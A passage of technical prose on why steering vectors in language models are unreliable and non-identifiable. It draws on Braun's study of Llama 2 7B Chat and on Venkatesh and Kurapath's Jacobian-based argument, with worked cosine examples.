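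Context dependence could explain these failures, since an average direction may suit few of the cases that went into it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides the best evidence besides Shafran and Geva's. It studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using steering vectors that were each the average of many differences between paired activations. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions, in which case the average is also closer in direction to each of them. For example, $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ average to $(3,0)$, which has a cosine of 0.95 with each, while $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ average to $(1,0)$, where the cosine is only 0.32.

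Braun also found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction. How well a direction detects a behaviour therefore gives some indication of how reliably that same direction will steer it, but does not guarantee that a different direction will steer it.

A further problem is that many different vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the first-order effect $Jv$. If $Jv_0=0$, then

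$$J(v+v_0)=Jv,$$

so no measurement of the output can distinguish $v$ from $v+v_0$, at least for small steps. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two units. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ then steer equally well. If the detection direction is $(0,1)$, its cosine with the first vector is 0 and with the second is 0.98. The angle between detection and control therefore depends on which steering vector a researcher happens to find.

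Their experiments are less decisive than the algebra. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as formality and politeness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and classifiers of the generated text detected little difference. But the added vectors did affect the network's output. When the researchers matched the lengths, the added vector moved the next-token logits by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector had. A trait score can therefore be too coarse to distinguish two vectors that affect the full output differently.

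Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate the ignored directions from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts. This covariance has at most 199 directions with nonzero variance, regardless of how the network uses the others, and low variance does not imply that $Jv_0=0$. They acknowledge that they did not verify the connection. Braun gives more direct evidence that different vectors can work equally well. Seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors with distinct directions but similar overall performance.

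This ambiguity is also limited because the output is sensitive to different directions in different contexts, and two vectors are interchangeable everywhere only if $Jv_0$ is zero in every context. Testing a steering vector on varied prompts, and measuring its effect on the whole output as well as the intended trait, would therefore rule out many alternatives that a single behavioural score can't distinguish.
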